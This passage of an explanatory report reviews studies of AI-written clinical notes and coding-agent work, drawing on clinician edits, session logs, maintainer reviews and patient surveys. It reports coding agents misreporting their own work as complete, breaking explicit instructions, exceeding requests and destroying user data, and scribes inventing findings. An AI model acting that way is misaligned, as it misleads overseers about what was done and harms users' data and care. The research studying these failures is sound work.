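| What the edit changed | Share of edit units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test, procedure or order | 40.0% | "EEG not done" → deleted |
| Symptom | 30.3% | "Cramping" → "Cramping at night" |
| Medication | 27.3% | "Keppra one pump" → "Keppra 500 mg" |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% | "epilepsy" → "refractory focal epilepsy" |
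| Past medical history | 18.9% | added a past visit to a kidney specialist |
| Social context | 17.8% | added "lives with spouse" |
| Name or personal details | 8.8% | corrected a misspelled name |
| Everyday or medical wording | 7.2% | "pain" → "myalgia" |
| Abbreviation | 4.5% | "right arm" → "R arm" |
| Certainty | 4.1% | "due to" → "likely due to" |
| Empathy or politeness | 3.1% | added "It was a pleasure to see Ms…" |

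The shares add up to more than 100% because a unit could have several codes. The coders agreed only moderately (0.568 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the figures are rough, especially for the rarer codes.

Keppra is an epilepsy drug that comes as tablets or a liquid, so a medically trained rater could see that "one pump" twice a day was wrong, but would need the prescription to know that the right dose was 500 mg. Another draft gave a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a disease that inflames the skin and muscles. The blood tests for it were negative, and the clinician changed the diagnosis to a less certain one, a suspected drug reaction. Clinicians also cut clauses such as "which she believes are related to her thyroid condition", or replaced them with something a colleague could check, such as the current dose of thyroid medicine. A rater might reasonably have preferred the original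 because it kept the patient's view.

Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited. In those notes, 40.0% of edit units involved a test or an order, but that figure doesn't measure how often the scribes got tests wrong. To calculate an error rate, the researchers would also have needed to count what the drafts got right and check each change against the recording. They had no audio and didn't judge whether either version was correct. Some edits probably fixed mistakes, while others probably added something the doctor knew from elsewhere or changed the wording to suit the doctor's preference.

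Clinicians made very few edits to tone. Tone seems to matter more in general ratings, such as Chatbot Arena's votes, which slightly favour a confident manner. The comparison is loose, because confidence is different from warmth and medical notes are different from chats. The drafts may also have been polite enough already, and clinicians might spend more effort on tone in a letter to a patient. Still, a company that chose its AI scribe by general ratings could end up improving tone, which clinicians rarely edit.

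### Cutting more than translating

Clinicians at Irvine told interviewers that they turn everyday speech into medical terms. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, measured how much of the editing this accounts for. They compared 71,173 drafted sections with the final versions by 241 clinicians who used the scribe Abridge between December 2023 and April 2025. A dictionary paired everyday terms with clinical ones, such as "high blood pressure" with "hypertension". The software counted a swap only if the everyday term disappeared from a section and the matching clinical term was new to it.

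The paper found 7,576 cases, in 5.8% of sections, where clinicians replaced an everyday term with a clinical one. But everyday terms became 28.1% less frequent and clinical terms 29.1% less frequent. If clinicians had mainly been translating, clinical terms should have become more common, so they were mostly cutting. They deleted about a million everyday terms, and the replacements account for less than 1% of these deletions by the paper's own section counts, although its text gives 1.2%.

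Many of the swaps were also trivial. Clinicians changed "therapy" to "treatment" in 99 sections and "medication" to "drug" in 96, but "high blood pressure" to "hypertension" in only ten. The method misses rewordings the dictionary doesn't list, so the true amount of translation is higher. Even so, a scribe that used medical vocabulary would probably save clinicians less work than one that wrote shorter drafts.

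Some clinicians edit much more than others. Among the 207 with enough notes to compare, 28 removed about eight times as many everyday terms on average as the 175 moderate editors. Four left these terms unchanged in every section. Specialty didn't clearly explain these differences, so personal habit may matter more.

### How often drafts are wrong

Measuring how often drafts are wrong requires checking them whether or not a clinician changed them. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis, checked 356 of their own drafts during a pilot in July and August 2024, usually on the day of the visit. They found something missing from 18% of the drafts and something invented in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe had wrongly included or misattributed something that somebody did say. The physicians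 judged that 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

Physicians gave 68% of the drafts a perfect score. In a separate set of 960 notes from the same pilot, physicians edited 85%. If the two sets were alike, physicians changed at least half of all notes without finding any of the faults the survey asked about. Many edits must therefore be matters of style, length or preference, so an edit is poor evidence of an error.

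Outside reviewers find very different error rates depending on how strict they are. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models then compared each of the 5,898 more important ones with the full transcript, under instructions to reject it if rejection was defensible, and a third model settled disagreements. Only 618 possible errors remained, but 31.3% of the notes contained at least one.

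Some of these errors were serious. Two of the scribes wrote up examination findings for telephone consultations, where nobody could have examined the patient. Another note recorded a definite aspirin allergy when the patient's answer was inaudible, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Access to a patient file, which the scribes lacked, would have prevented some errors, such as invented names. The rate falls to 24.8% if invented identities and dates are excluded.

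Fox and colleagues then had one of the models recheck a fifth of the notes with a more lenient instruction to keep any candidate error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Neither figure is the true rate. Two clinicians judged all 13 of the important candidate errors they reviewed from the strict panel's rejections to be real, so the strict count is probably too low by a clinician's standard. But they also accepted nearly everything else they reviewed, so they may have been easy to persuade.

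This helps explain why published error rates differ so much. Missing information made up 23.1% of the errors that Fox and colleagues counted, but between 54% and 86% in earlier audits. When Fox and colleagues counted notes instead of errors, as Taylor and colleagues did, they found missing information in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis.

Doctors' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's comparison that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. In a Veterans Health Administration study described by NEJM Clinician, six raters scored the overall quality of notes that 11 AI scribes and three clinicians had written from recordings of five simulated visits. The raters did not know who had written each note. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports that the AI scribes scored lower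 in all ten areas and were weakest at being thorough, organised and useful. A count of individual errors could easily miss poor organisation.

### Hedging in interviews and in edits

The interview and edit findings on certainty seem inconsistent. Guo and colleagues cite 17 of the 30 clinicians in their interview paper as adjusting how certain a draft sounds. But only 29 of the 713 edit units changed how certain the note was, fewer than the 32 that changed an abbreviation.

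Much of the gap arises because the interview figure counts people who make such changes at all, while the edit figure is a share of all changes. Twenty-nine certainty edits in 200 edited notes is about one for every seven notes. At that rate, a clinician who edited 50 notes would have softened or strengthened a claim about seven times, often enough to remember doing so in an interview.

Interviewers showed examples of only five kinds of edit, and one was edits to certainty, so certainty was much more prominent in the interviews than in the edits.

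Counting certainty edits may also understate their importance. The edit study gives the same weight to shortening "right arm" as to withdrawing a diagnosis, and Guo and colleagues didn't grade edits by the harm the original wording could have caused. Clinicians remember certainty edits well, which is consistent with those edits being important but doesn't prove that they prevented harm.

Differences between tools are a less convincing explanation. The interviews were about Abridge in early 2026, while the edits were to drafts from two scribes and ended in August 2025, so later drafts could have been worded more confidently. But changes to certainty made up similar shares of the edits to each scribe's drafts, at 4.6% and 3.5%.

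A much larger count suggests that clinicians only mildly prefer caution. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched 62,811 pairs of draft and final sections for 536 words and phrases related to certainty. When clinicians reworded sentences, they made 3,440 sections more tentative and 2,516 more certain. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly". These notes also come from Irvine, so the result isn't independent confirmation from another hospital.

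Even this mild preference may partly be a side effect of length, because clinicians' rewording made the text longer. The word list includes "or" and "if", and 386 of its entries signal doubt while only 46 signal certainty, so longer text will tend to look more doubtful. The paper's averages come to about 2.9 listed terms per 100 words before rewording and 3.0 after, so most of the increase in hedging came from the added length.

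However, some hedging may be hidden in edits to content. Clinicians added 77,981 listed terms in new sentences and 10,381 in reworded ones. A doctor who adds "this is probably a drug reaction" adds a diagnosis and expresses doubt about it, and a coder could easily record only the diagnosis.

Independent reviewers also struggle to agree on what counts as overconfident. Plans or possibilities written as done or definite made up 9% of the candidates in Fox and colleagues' audit. The strict panel upheld only 4.5% of the candidates in this category, the lowest share for any category, while the model upheld at least 63% under the gentler instruction. Reviewers can check a wrong dose against the transcript, but they often have to use judgment to decide whether "due to" should be "likely due to".

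The interviews and the edits are therefore compatible. Many clinicians sometimes soften a draft's wording, but this is a small part of their editing, and they often make the wording firmer. Neither the interviews nor the edits show how much overconfident wording they leave in place.

### What an unedited sentence can tell us

A clinician's decision to leave a sentence unchanged is good evidence that the sentence is right only if the clinician would probably have changed a wrong one. Suppose 10% of the sentences in a draft are wrong. If clinicians correct 90% of the wrong sentences, only about 1% of the sentences they leave unchanged are wrong. If they correct only 10% of them, about 9% of the unchanged sentences are wrong, which is hardly better than the original draft.

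To learn which is closer to the truth, researchers would need the recording, the draft and the signed note from the same consultations. None of the studies above compared all three, but there are several reasons to expect errors to remain in signed notes.

Clinicians may not read AI drafts closely. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) argues that people under time pressure review a draft less thoroughly when it looks good enough, and that errors then spread as staff copy text from one note to the next. In the Davis pilot, physicians left 14.9% of the 960 notes unedited. Many of those were no doubt fine, but the edit records don't show whether a physician read a note carefully and found nothing to change or barely looked at it.

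Other errors are easy to miss because they sound natural. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, the physician Rebecca Andrews describes a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein. The AI scribe inferred that she was vegetarian. Omissions can be even harder to notice.

Sometimes the clinician can't detect the error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe carried 11 into the note and the other carried 12. Of the ten errors that affected the patient's words, one scribe carried over eight and the other all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language understands only the interpreter's version, so the draft will match what the doctor remembers.

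Clinicians may also notice a fault and decide that it isn't worth fixing, or fix it without telling anyone. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the comments that physicians at a large US hospital system sent from within Abridge. The physicians commented on 467 of 50,123 consultations. One physician wrote 151 of the comments, and 415 of the 470 physicians wrote none. Dai and colleagues warn that a lack of feedback doesn't imply a lack of safety concerns.

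Edits do not always improve the note. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026), a companion to the hedging study, Zhou, Guo and colleagues searched 66,297 pairs of draft and final sections for 251 terms that can stigmatise patients. Clinicians removed at least one such term from only 23.2% of the draft sections that contained any. They also added terms more often than they removed them, so the share of sections with such a term rose from 21.4% in the drafts to 24.0% in the final notes.

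Many of these matches are probably harmless. The most common term in the drafts was "control", which often refers to controlling something like blood pressure. But "refused" can make a patient sound difficult, and it was among the terms clinicians added most often. They added it 109 times and removed it 12 times.

Zhou and colleagues also excluded 32,034 of their original 98,331 pairs because the final section was empty. Clinicians may have deleted or never used some of these drafts. If so, studies of edits miss some of the clearest rejections, because a draft that nobody kept has no edits to count.

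## Coding session logs and maintainers' reviews of AI-written code

Coding session logs record people's complaints about an AI's work as well as their changes to it. Some open-source developers publish these logs, so researchers can study thousands of sessions instead of the 13 that Huang and colleagues watched.

### How much agent-written code people keep

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing public collection of such logs. They come from developers who have installed Entire.io, an open-source tool that saves each session's transcript and links it to the *commits*, the changes a developer saves to the project's history. The first release, in April 2026, covered 205 projects. The second, with data up to September 2026, covers 707 projects and almost 18,000 sessions by 589 people. The figures below come from the second release unless stated otherwise.

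Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit in order to trace which of the agent's lines reached a commit. They report two measures:

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

survival rate = agent lines in the commit / agent lines left when the agent finished

Developers committed 59.4% of the lines the agents wrote, a measure called efficiency. The survival rate, which excludes lines the agents later replaced themselves, was 65.4%. Most of the uncommitted lines were ones that people deleted, which made up about 30% of everything the agents wrote. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions to see whether people had reused the code in another form, and in 92 cases nothing like it reappeared.

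Efficiency was only 44.3% in the April release. Agents may have improved, but the collection also changed. It included many more projects, and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

People may keep code because it is good or because they didn't look at it closely. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. People kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 55.9% when they wrote some of the code themselves. But an automatic security scanner raised 0.47 new warnings per 1,000 lines of vibe-coded work, about three times the rate for jointly written code. Not every warning is a real weakness, and a third of the warnings came from a single rule. Still, a company that judged its agent by how much code survived would favor vibe-coded sessions despite their higher rate of security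 warnings.

The survival figures are probably too high, because the collection has no logs of sessions that developers abandoned without committing anything. Studies of edited clinical notes have a similar gap. The figures also cover only the 48% of sessions in which the researchers could match lines to commits unambiguously.

### Pushback and ordinary steering

In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. They interrupted it on 4.5% and pushed back after it had finished on 45.7%. Pushback includes rejections, reports that something still doesn't work, and corrections, such as pointing out that the agent changed the wrong file. The agent stopped to ask a question only about 3% of the time.

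The pushback count also includes some ordinary changes of mind. Baumann and colleagues had an AI model label the prompts and told it to count remarks such as "on second thought, skip the tests" as corrections. A developer who says this has changed the task, and the agent may have done nothing wrong. User interface design was one of the two topics with the most pushback, at 74%, and people often don't know what they want from an interface until they see a version they dislike.

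Interruptions can also be a sign of good supervision. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was to move from a finished plan to carrying it out, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all agent actions. These developers seem to have read the plan and redirected the agent before it changed any code.

The labels also contain errors. On 100 test prompts, the AI model agreed with the human label on whether a prompt was pushback 79% of the time, while two people working separately agreed on 94% of a similar set. Baumann and colleagues advise against taking the labels at face value. The 50% figure is therefore better evidence of how much steering agents need than of how often they fail.

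### Seven kinds of breakdown

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what goes wrong, using 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from the early SWE-chat data, so the two studies overlap. The other 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, and covered September 2024 to April 2026. Most of the SpecStory sessions took place in code editors such as Cursor, while SWE-chat covers agents that developers run from the command line.

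Tang and colleagues use *misalignment* to mean a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed possible episodes with supporting quotations, then checked the list and cut it from 29,896 candidates to 16,118. In about 39% of the discarded cases, the model had flagged something the developer never complained about. In another 36%, it had flagged the agent for not doing something that the agent might have done outside the log.

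Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. The model then sorted the episodes into categories that the researchers had developed by reading samples, and its choices matched the experts' 84% of the time. It was less reliable on causes, where it matched the experts 72% of the time.

The table gives the share of episodes in each category, with an example from the study. The last column is an inference about what a rater would need to see to notice the fault.

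| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example | What a rater would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration | The earlier instructions |
| Misread the request | 27.0% | Added endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages | What the developer meant |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Declared a task complete, although the feature failed on first use | The real state of the program |
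| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong year | The code and a way to run it |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.6% | Blamed outdated settings for errors in the project's own files | The project's files |
| Did more than the request | 10.2% | Changed a slide's layout when asked why it was landscape | The request and a list of changes |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | Used the syntax of a different command line | The error message |

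The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode could have more than one label.

These episodes are much rarer than pushback. Tang and colleagues found about five per 100 user messages in command-line sessions, while Baumann and colleagues counted pushback on 46 of every 100 prompts. Part of the gap comes from how the studies counted, because a developer may object several times in one episode and Tang and colleagues kept only well-supported cases. But the gap is so large that much pushback is probably ordinary steering.

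In most episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. In 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, and in 11 of the 16,118 episodes it did damage that was hard to reverse. The paper also reports that, of the problems the logs show being resolved, the agent fixed 91.5% after pushback. This figure is partly a result of the method, which didn't count mistakes the agent noticed and fixed before anybody objected.

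### Failures that a single answer can't show

Someone comparing two finished pieces of code can look for faults or run tests, but three of the categories are much harder to catch this way.

A rater can recognize a *broken instruction* only if they know the instruction, which may be many messages back. One developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent changed the cloud settings, which the developer said destroyed existing user data, and then proposed changes that would have deleted the data again. A rater who hadn't seen the first deletion might have thought the proposed changes were a reasonable way to set up the login. Nvidia's raters saw conversations of at most 2,000 words, while one in 20 command-line sessions had at least 59 user messages, not counting anything the agent wrote.

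*Exceeding the request* can still produce working code, so tests don't necessarily detect it. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 6,724 code changes that solved their task and found 2,717 unneeded edits in them. The paper also simulated a clean-up that removed each edit if the agent's own tests still passed without it. This removed 70% of the unneeded edits, but 23% stayed because the agent's tests depended on them. More than 40% of all the edits it removed were needed. An expert rater with the request and the full list of changes could catch some of the excess, but would have to know the project well to tell which edits were needed.

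*Misreporting* is perhaps the failure that preference data is most likely to encourage. In one session that Tang and colleagues quote, a developer asked the agent to check carefully that a feature was complete. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place, and the developer's next message reported a missing database column. A rater comparing two reports without being able to run the program could easily prefer a claim of success to a list of gaps. Raters could catch the false report if they had the program and time to try it.

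Breakdowns fell by roughly 0.8 episodes per 100 user messages each month between February 2025 and April 2026. Broken instructions and misreporting grew as a share of the total, while faulty code and wrong diagnoses shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code, which tests can measure, more than following a developer's constraints or reporting honestly, which are harder to measure.

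That explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it. Developers moved towards command-line agents during the period, and those sessions had fewer breakdowns per message, but a higher share of the breakdowns were broken instructions. When the researchers analysed editors and the command line separately, the rise in broken instructions remained in both, but the rise in misreporting was no longer statistically significant in either. A rising share can also hide an improvement when the total is falling. If breakdowns halved while the share of broken instructions rose from 30% to 40%, the number of broken instructions would still fall by a third.

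### What the logs leave out

Both collections come from public projects whose developers chose to publish their sessions. These developers are probably keener on AI than most, and their projects may differ from the private code that companies maintain. About 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from Entire.io's own developers.

The logs also under-record some kinds of failure. A developer who has to stop an agent from rewriting half the project will probably say so, but one who fixes a small bug without comment leaves no objection for an AI labeller to find. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this. Faulty code may therefore be a larger part of the problem than its 17.8% share suggests.

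A log also can't show how well a developer understands the result. For *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded the screens of ten experienced developers who used GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar project, then asked them to explain what they had built. One had passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, while another had passed few but explained it well. The groups of developers who most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time testing it themselves. Ten people are too few to generalise from, but the results show why a logged request such as "check that this works" is poor evidence that the developer checked anything.

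### Would a maintainer accept it?

On a shared project, programmers submit changes as *pull requests*, and the maintainer decides whether to accept, or *merge*, them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, in which models that did well on coding tests often wrote changes that maintainers wouldn't merge.

For the main experiment, which METR published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. The AI agent receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its change passes hidden tests. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the changes, and the maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI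 had written each one. Of the changes they reviewed, 265 had passed the tests.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own project's past decisions. To allow for this, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68%, so METR divided the acceptance rates for AI-written changes by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this correction, about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

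The correction is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human-written changes. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be from 54% to 80%. A raw rate of 34% would become 63% after correction at the low end of that range and 43% at the high end. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

Maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests for three main reasons: the change didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was too wordy or ignored the project's standards. Better tests could catch more of the first two kinds of failure, but quality depends on how a particular project's maintainers want its code written. Some failures became less serious as the models improved. Maintainers accepted changes from Claude 4 Opus hardly more often than those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of Opus's rejected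 changes failed only on quality.

The agents may be capable of better work than these results show. They had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting might solve many of the quality problems, and all five models are now old. The review also differed from normal practice in ways that could help or hurt the agents. Maintainers had no access to the automatic checks they usually rely on, but they overlooked missing tests, which favoured the AI-written changes.

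### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also reject correct code. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had experienced engineers audit 138 of the benchmark's tasks, with at least six engineers per task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description didn't name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

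OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because its o3 model couldn't solve them reliably, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. OpenAI also found that leading models from several companies had been trained on some of the problems and solutions and could reproduce parts of them.

METR's maintainers found less evidence of unfair tests. They reviewed 31 AI-written changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem. With a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as 18%. A change that fails a flawed test may also still be wrong, because the agent may have made other mistakes. The two findings can therefore both be true, and neither undermines METR's main result, which concerns changes that passed.

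In the same article, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests were again too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the 30% estimate is right, those models must have passed some broken tasks, because only about 70% of the tasks are sound.

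Training on test results can therefore penalize good work that fails a test and reward bad work that passes. Maintainers can catch both errors, but their time is scarce.

### Newer models and written merge criteria

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, is meant to capture maintainers' standards in advance. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. More than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from 36 projects they maintain, and Lu and colleagues report that the developers spent over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the developers wrote down what would stop them from merging a change and what would only make it worse. A solution that fails any essential criterion, called a *blocker*, scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the weighted criteria it meets.

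Some criteria check for faults that ordinary tests miss. One kind limits which files an agent may change and how much. Another requires the agent's own tests to fail on the original, broken code, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the problem.

In one task, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout the project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program worked correctly, but if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The maintainer treated this as a reason not to merge. An expert rater could spot the fault, but would have to consider how the code might change as well as what it does now.

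Newer models do much better. On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% in June 2026, and The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports 29.3% for Claude Fable 5. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, with reference solutions that change 67% more files on average. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it, compared with 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, compared with 53.3%.

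A solution can clear every blocker and still lose points on style, so these scores aren't the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. Claude Opus 5.5 must have cleared all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably in more. The tasks are also harder than most everyday work, so the scores can't be compared directly with METR's result. The maintainers wrote the criteria, but tests and AI graders applied them to each solution, so a fault that nobody had thought to write down could still get through.

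### What a merge records

Maintainers also review large numbers of AI-written changes as part of their normal work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier research in which maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. In one comparison, this was true even when the same developers submitted both kinds to the same projects.

A rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the code was bad. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected fixes by agents. In 17.3% of cases the pull request had been inactive for a long time, and in 5.9% another change had replaced it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 pull requests and concluded that merge rates reflect both an agent's ability and how a project handles its work. If a company counted every rejection as a sign of bad code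 when training its agent, the training signal would partly reflect how busy the maintainers were.

Acceptance is also weaker evidence of code quality than it seems. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers merged 73.5% of the agent-written clean-ups of Python code. Many of these introduced new code-quality warnings, though often while removing old ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that agents had written to speed up programs, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

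## What patients and clients add to the professionals' account

Most of the evidence so far relies on professionals' edits, complaints or approval to judge whether an AI's work was good. The records also affect the patients and clients they describe, but researchers seldom ask those people for their views. The few studies that do mostly ask whether they accept AI note-taking at all.

### Patients with a scribe in the room

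Stanford Health Care emailed a survey to patients after visits between May and July 2025 in which their clinician had used an ambient scribe. *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,202 responses from English-speaking adults. Of the respondents, 73.6% wanted the clinician to use the scribe again, 18.9% didn't, and the rest left the question blank. Most (70.1%) had found the scribe helpful.

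These patients accepted the scribe under fairly favorable conditions. Clinicians had to tell them about the recording, which they could refuse. Clinicians also reviewed the draft note, and patients could read the final version online. Because the same conditions applied to everyone, the survey can't show which conditions mattered. Patients who refused the scribe didn't get these questions. Nearly 60% of respondents were 70 or older, the response rate is unknown, and Shah and colleagues didn't ask about privacy, trust or accuracy.

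Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) asked about privacy in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*. They surveyed 103 patients of NYU Langone Health in New York who had already experienced an AI scribe, and observed and interviewed 18 clinicians. After a brief description of the tool, 81.6% of the patients consented to it. After a fuller description that covered the AI features, data storage and the companies involved, 55.3% did. High acceptance may therefore depend partly on patients knowing little about the tool.

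Many of the New York patients also expected to hold things back if a scribe was listening. About 35% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health, 41% about sexual health and 51% about illicit activity. These are predictions, and people may behave differently in the consulting room. But if a patient does keep quiet about drug use, the draft will still match the recording. Neither the doctor nor a rater with the full transcript would find anything to correct, because only the patient knows what was left out.

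In a smaller British survey, *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026) questioned 55 people in the waiting room of a fracture clinic. About 48% said they would probably opt in to a scribe and 24% said they probably wouldn't. The most common choice was to give consent every time. Assurances about data protection would have reassured the most people, followed by a chance to review the notes. Of the 54 who answered, 13 preferred not to be told that a scribe was in use.

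### Carers and the social worker's check

Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, tested whether the way a social worker takes notes affects how fair carers think the process is. The team, led from the University of York, recruited 1,127 carers in England through an online panel and kept the 1,102 who passed an attention check. Each carer read one of three versions, assigned at random, of a story about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful while a social worker assesses what care Alex needs. In the first version, the social worker types notes. In the second, AI summarises a recording and the social worker checks and corrects the summary. In the third, the social worker uses the AI summary unchecked. The carers then rated the process on nine measures of fairness. The table gives average ratings for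 four of them, where 5 is the most favourable.

| Measure | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| Transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| Treated Alex as a person, not a case | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Respected Alex's privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |

The carers rated the checked AI summary about as highly as typed notes on six of the nine measures. (The count in the article's text is five, but its results show six.) They rated typed notes higher on privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting no more information than necessary. They rated the unchecked AI summary lower than the checked one on nearly every measure.

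In their written comments, carers who cautiously favoured the tools wanted a person to check the summary and make the decision. They also wanted the client to give consent and be able to see and correct the summary. Even the most enthusiastic carers wanted to keep the human check. One opponent asked whether the AI would notice if somebody changed their mind or would "just take the first answer". Clinicians at Irvine had complained of the same fault in their drafts.

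The carers were judging a story, and only 10% had been through a needs assessment themselves, although about half cared for someone who had. The story also leaves out whether Alex agreed to the recording, which may explain some of the low privacy scores. It describes a careful check, but some British social workers spend two minutes looking for glaring errors, so real clients may get something between the checked and unchecked versions without knowing how carefully it was checked.

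### A bias that doesn't show in one note

Clients can correct a summary of their own case, but they can't see how the same tool describes other people. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) of the London School of Economics compared summaries of care notes that differed only in the client's gender.

Rickman started with social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, written for a London council between 2010 and 2020. An AI model made a second version of each, turning Mrs Smith into Mr Smith and "she" into "he". Rickman left out cases where the swap would make no sense, such as a history of mastectomy, and dropped pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number or length, leaving 617 pairs. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, which produced 29,616 summaries.

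Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women. BART and T5, two models from 2019, showed some, and Google's Gemma, released in 2024 like Llama 3, showed the most.

| Terms in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men | Difference for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health (all terms) | 14,391 | 15,065 | +5% |
| Mental health (all terms) | 3,351 | 3,623 | +8% |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 | +35% |
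| "Complex" | 105 | 167 | +59% |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 | too few to say |

In one pair, Gemma's summary for a man included his hospital admission after a fall, delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The summary for the woman with the same notes included only "subsequent health complications". Summaries about women also tended to open by describing the text instead of the person. Rickman found very few invented diagnoses, so the gap came mainly from omissions.

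Gemma's summaries about men had a more negative tone overall because they mentioned more illness. Councils allocate care according to need, so a client whose illnesses are missing from the summary could lose out. A company that checked only for unkind language might have concluded instead that men were getting the worse treatment. Rickman didn't test whether social workers would offer less care after reading these summaries, and meeting the client should correct some false impressions.

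Raters would be unlikely to notice the problem, because both summaries they compare would describe Mrs Smith, and neither would show what the model would write about Mr Smith. A social worker who knows Mrs Smith might add the missing chest infection back, but would have no reason to think its absence was more than an ordinary omission.

The differences are also too small to notice in daily work. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, so men got one extra physical health term in every five or six summaries. If "complex" never appeared twice in the same summary, it appeared in 4.5% of those about men and 2.8% of those about women. Even if clients were otherwise identical, somebody would need to read about 2,000 summaries for each gender to have an 80% chance of finding that gap statistically significant. Interviews and observation would miss it because nobody at work sees the paired version.

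### Old models and newer tests

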